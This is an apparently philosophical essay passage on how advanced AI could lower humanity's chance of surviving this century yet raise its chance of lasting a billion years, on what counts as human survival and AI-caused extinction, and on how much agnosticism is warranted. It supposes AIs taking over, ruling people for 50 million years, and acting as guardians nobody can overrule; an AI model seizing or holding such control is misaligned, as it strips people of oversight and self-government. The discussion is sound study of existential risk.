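AI could make humanity less likely to survive this century but more likely to survive a billion years. Suppose, for illustration, that without advanced AI, humanity has a 2 percent chance of dying out this century and a 5 percent chance of lasting a billion years. With AI, the first figure might rise to 20 percent and the second to 30 percent, because AIs could keep a protective order in place over the long term. AI would then be the greatest danger of the century and also the main reason to expect a very long future.

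A protective order could itself be a catastrophe. If nobody can ever overrule the guardians, humanity may survive for a billion years in the permanent disempowerment that Nesov fears.

### Who would be surviving?

Even if we could foresee the future perfectly, it would be unclear what counts as human after a billion years. A billion years ago, our ancestors were single cells. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so a billion years is about a thousand times the normal lifespan of a species like ours. *Homo sapiens* could last that long only if something stopped it from evolving, such as AIs that kept restoring the original genes.

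Bostrom counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity. He thinks that permanently preventing humans from changing their nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it were the most reliable way to keep *Homo sapiens* alive for a billion years.

Bostrom's broader wording makes the definition of survival easier to meet, but it raises other questions. Suppose people die out and, 300 million years later, the descendants of some other animal build cities. Bostrom thinks this is conceivable but far from certain. He would still count the earlier extinction as an existential catastrophe if it was premature, partly because the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. If AIs outlive us, whether humanity has survived depends on their moral standing.

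The other problem is deciding what counts as extinction caused by AI. Suppose AIs take over this century, treat people well for 50 million years, and then humanity dies out, perhaps because the AIs lost interest or because a disease arose that free humans might have cured. It is unclear whether AI would have caused the extinction in either case.

One natural test is to ask how long people would have lasted without the takeover, and compare that with their 50 million years under AI rule. If the answer is a million years, AI rule lengthened their future by 49 million years, but if it is a billion, AI rule shortened it by 95 percent. Nobody could know which, even at the end, because the other history never happened. The length of time doesn't settle the question either, because 50 million years is many times the lifespan of an ordinary mammal species but only a twentieth of the time Parfit had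 in mind.

Definitions based on control or expected value avoid the puzzle because they depend on the takeover, not on when the last human dies. Only a definition based on extinction requires tracing a cause through 50 million years of history. People who use such a definition usually have a much shorter period in mind, and could remove the problem by stating that period. Greenblatt, for example, counts only extinctions within 300 years of a takeover.

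### How much agnosticism is justified

It seems right to decline to give a precise probability that humanity will survive a billion years. An estimate of 50 percent is a strong claim, because it implies at least an even chance that the risk will fall almost to zero and stay there. An estimate of 0.005 percent is a strong claim in the other direction. A range from well under 1 percent to well over half seems defensible, and giving a range that wide is close to having no opinion.

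Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to make strong arguments about existential risk from superintelligence. First, the most convincing argument would describe in detail how to destroy humanity, and publishing it would create the danger. Second, a convincing warning changes what people do, and so may prevent what it predicts. Third, if a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, the route doesn't need superhuman intelligence, so the dangers distinctive to superintelligence are ones that nobody can describe in detail. The second reason is stronger over a billion years, because people will have more time to respond to whatever dangers they notice.

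Nielsen also warns against a kind of hubris in which pessimists mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". In the 1970s many people thought that population growth would end in calamity, and few foresaw the changes that mostly defused the problem. People who argue that humanity must eventually run out of luck make a similar leap if they assume that nobody will ever find a way to stop relying on it.

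But someone can be agnostic about the next billion years without being agnostic about the next thirty. Researchers can test whether present AI systems deceive their users, track how fast systems improve, and see what companies plan to build. They can also make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a takeover if companies build superintelligence without better methods of control, and these remain useful even if they persuade people to change course. Nielsen has no strong view about the size of the risk, but thinks it large enough to take very seriously. His three reasons also apply to near-term arguments and explain why these rarely convince everyone, but they don't make the evidence worthless.

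A person can say how a danger in this century affects the distant future without knowing how long that future will be. Let s be the chance that humanity lasts a billion years if it gets through this century. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone before 2100, and there are no other dangers in that time, the chance of lasting a billion years is 0.9 × s. Removing the danger raises that chance by about 11 percent, to s, whether s is 50 percent or one in a million. This assumes that s is the same in both cases. If people could remove the danger only by never building advanced AI, they would also lose any protection AI might have provided later, which might lower s.
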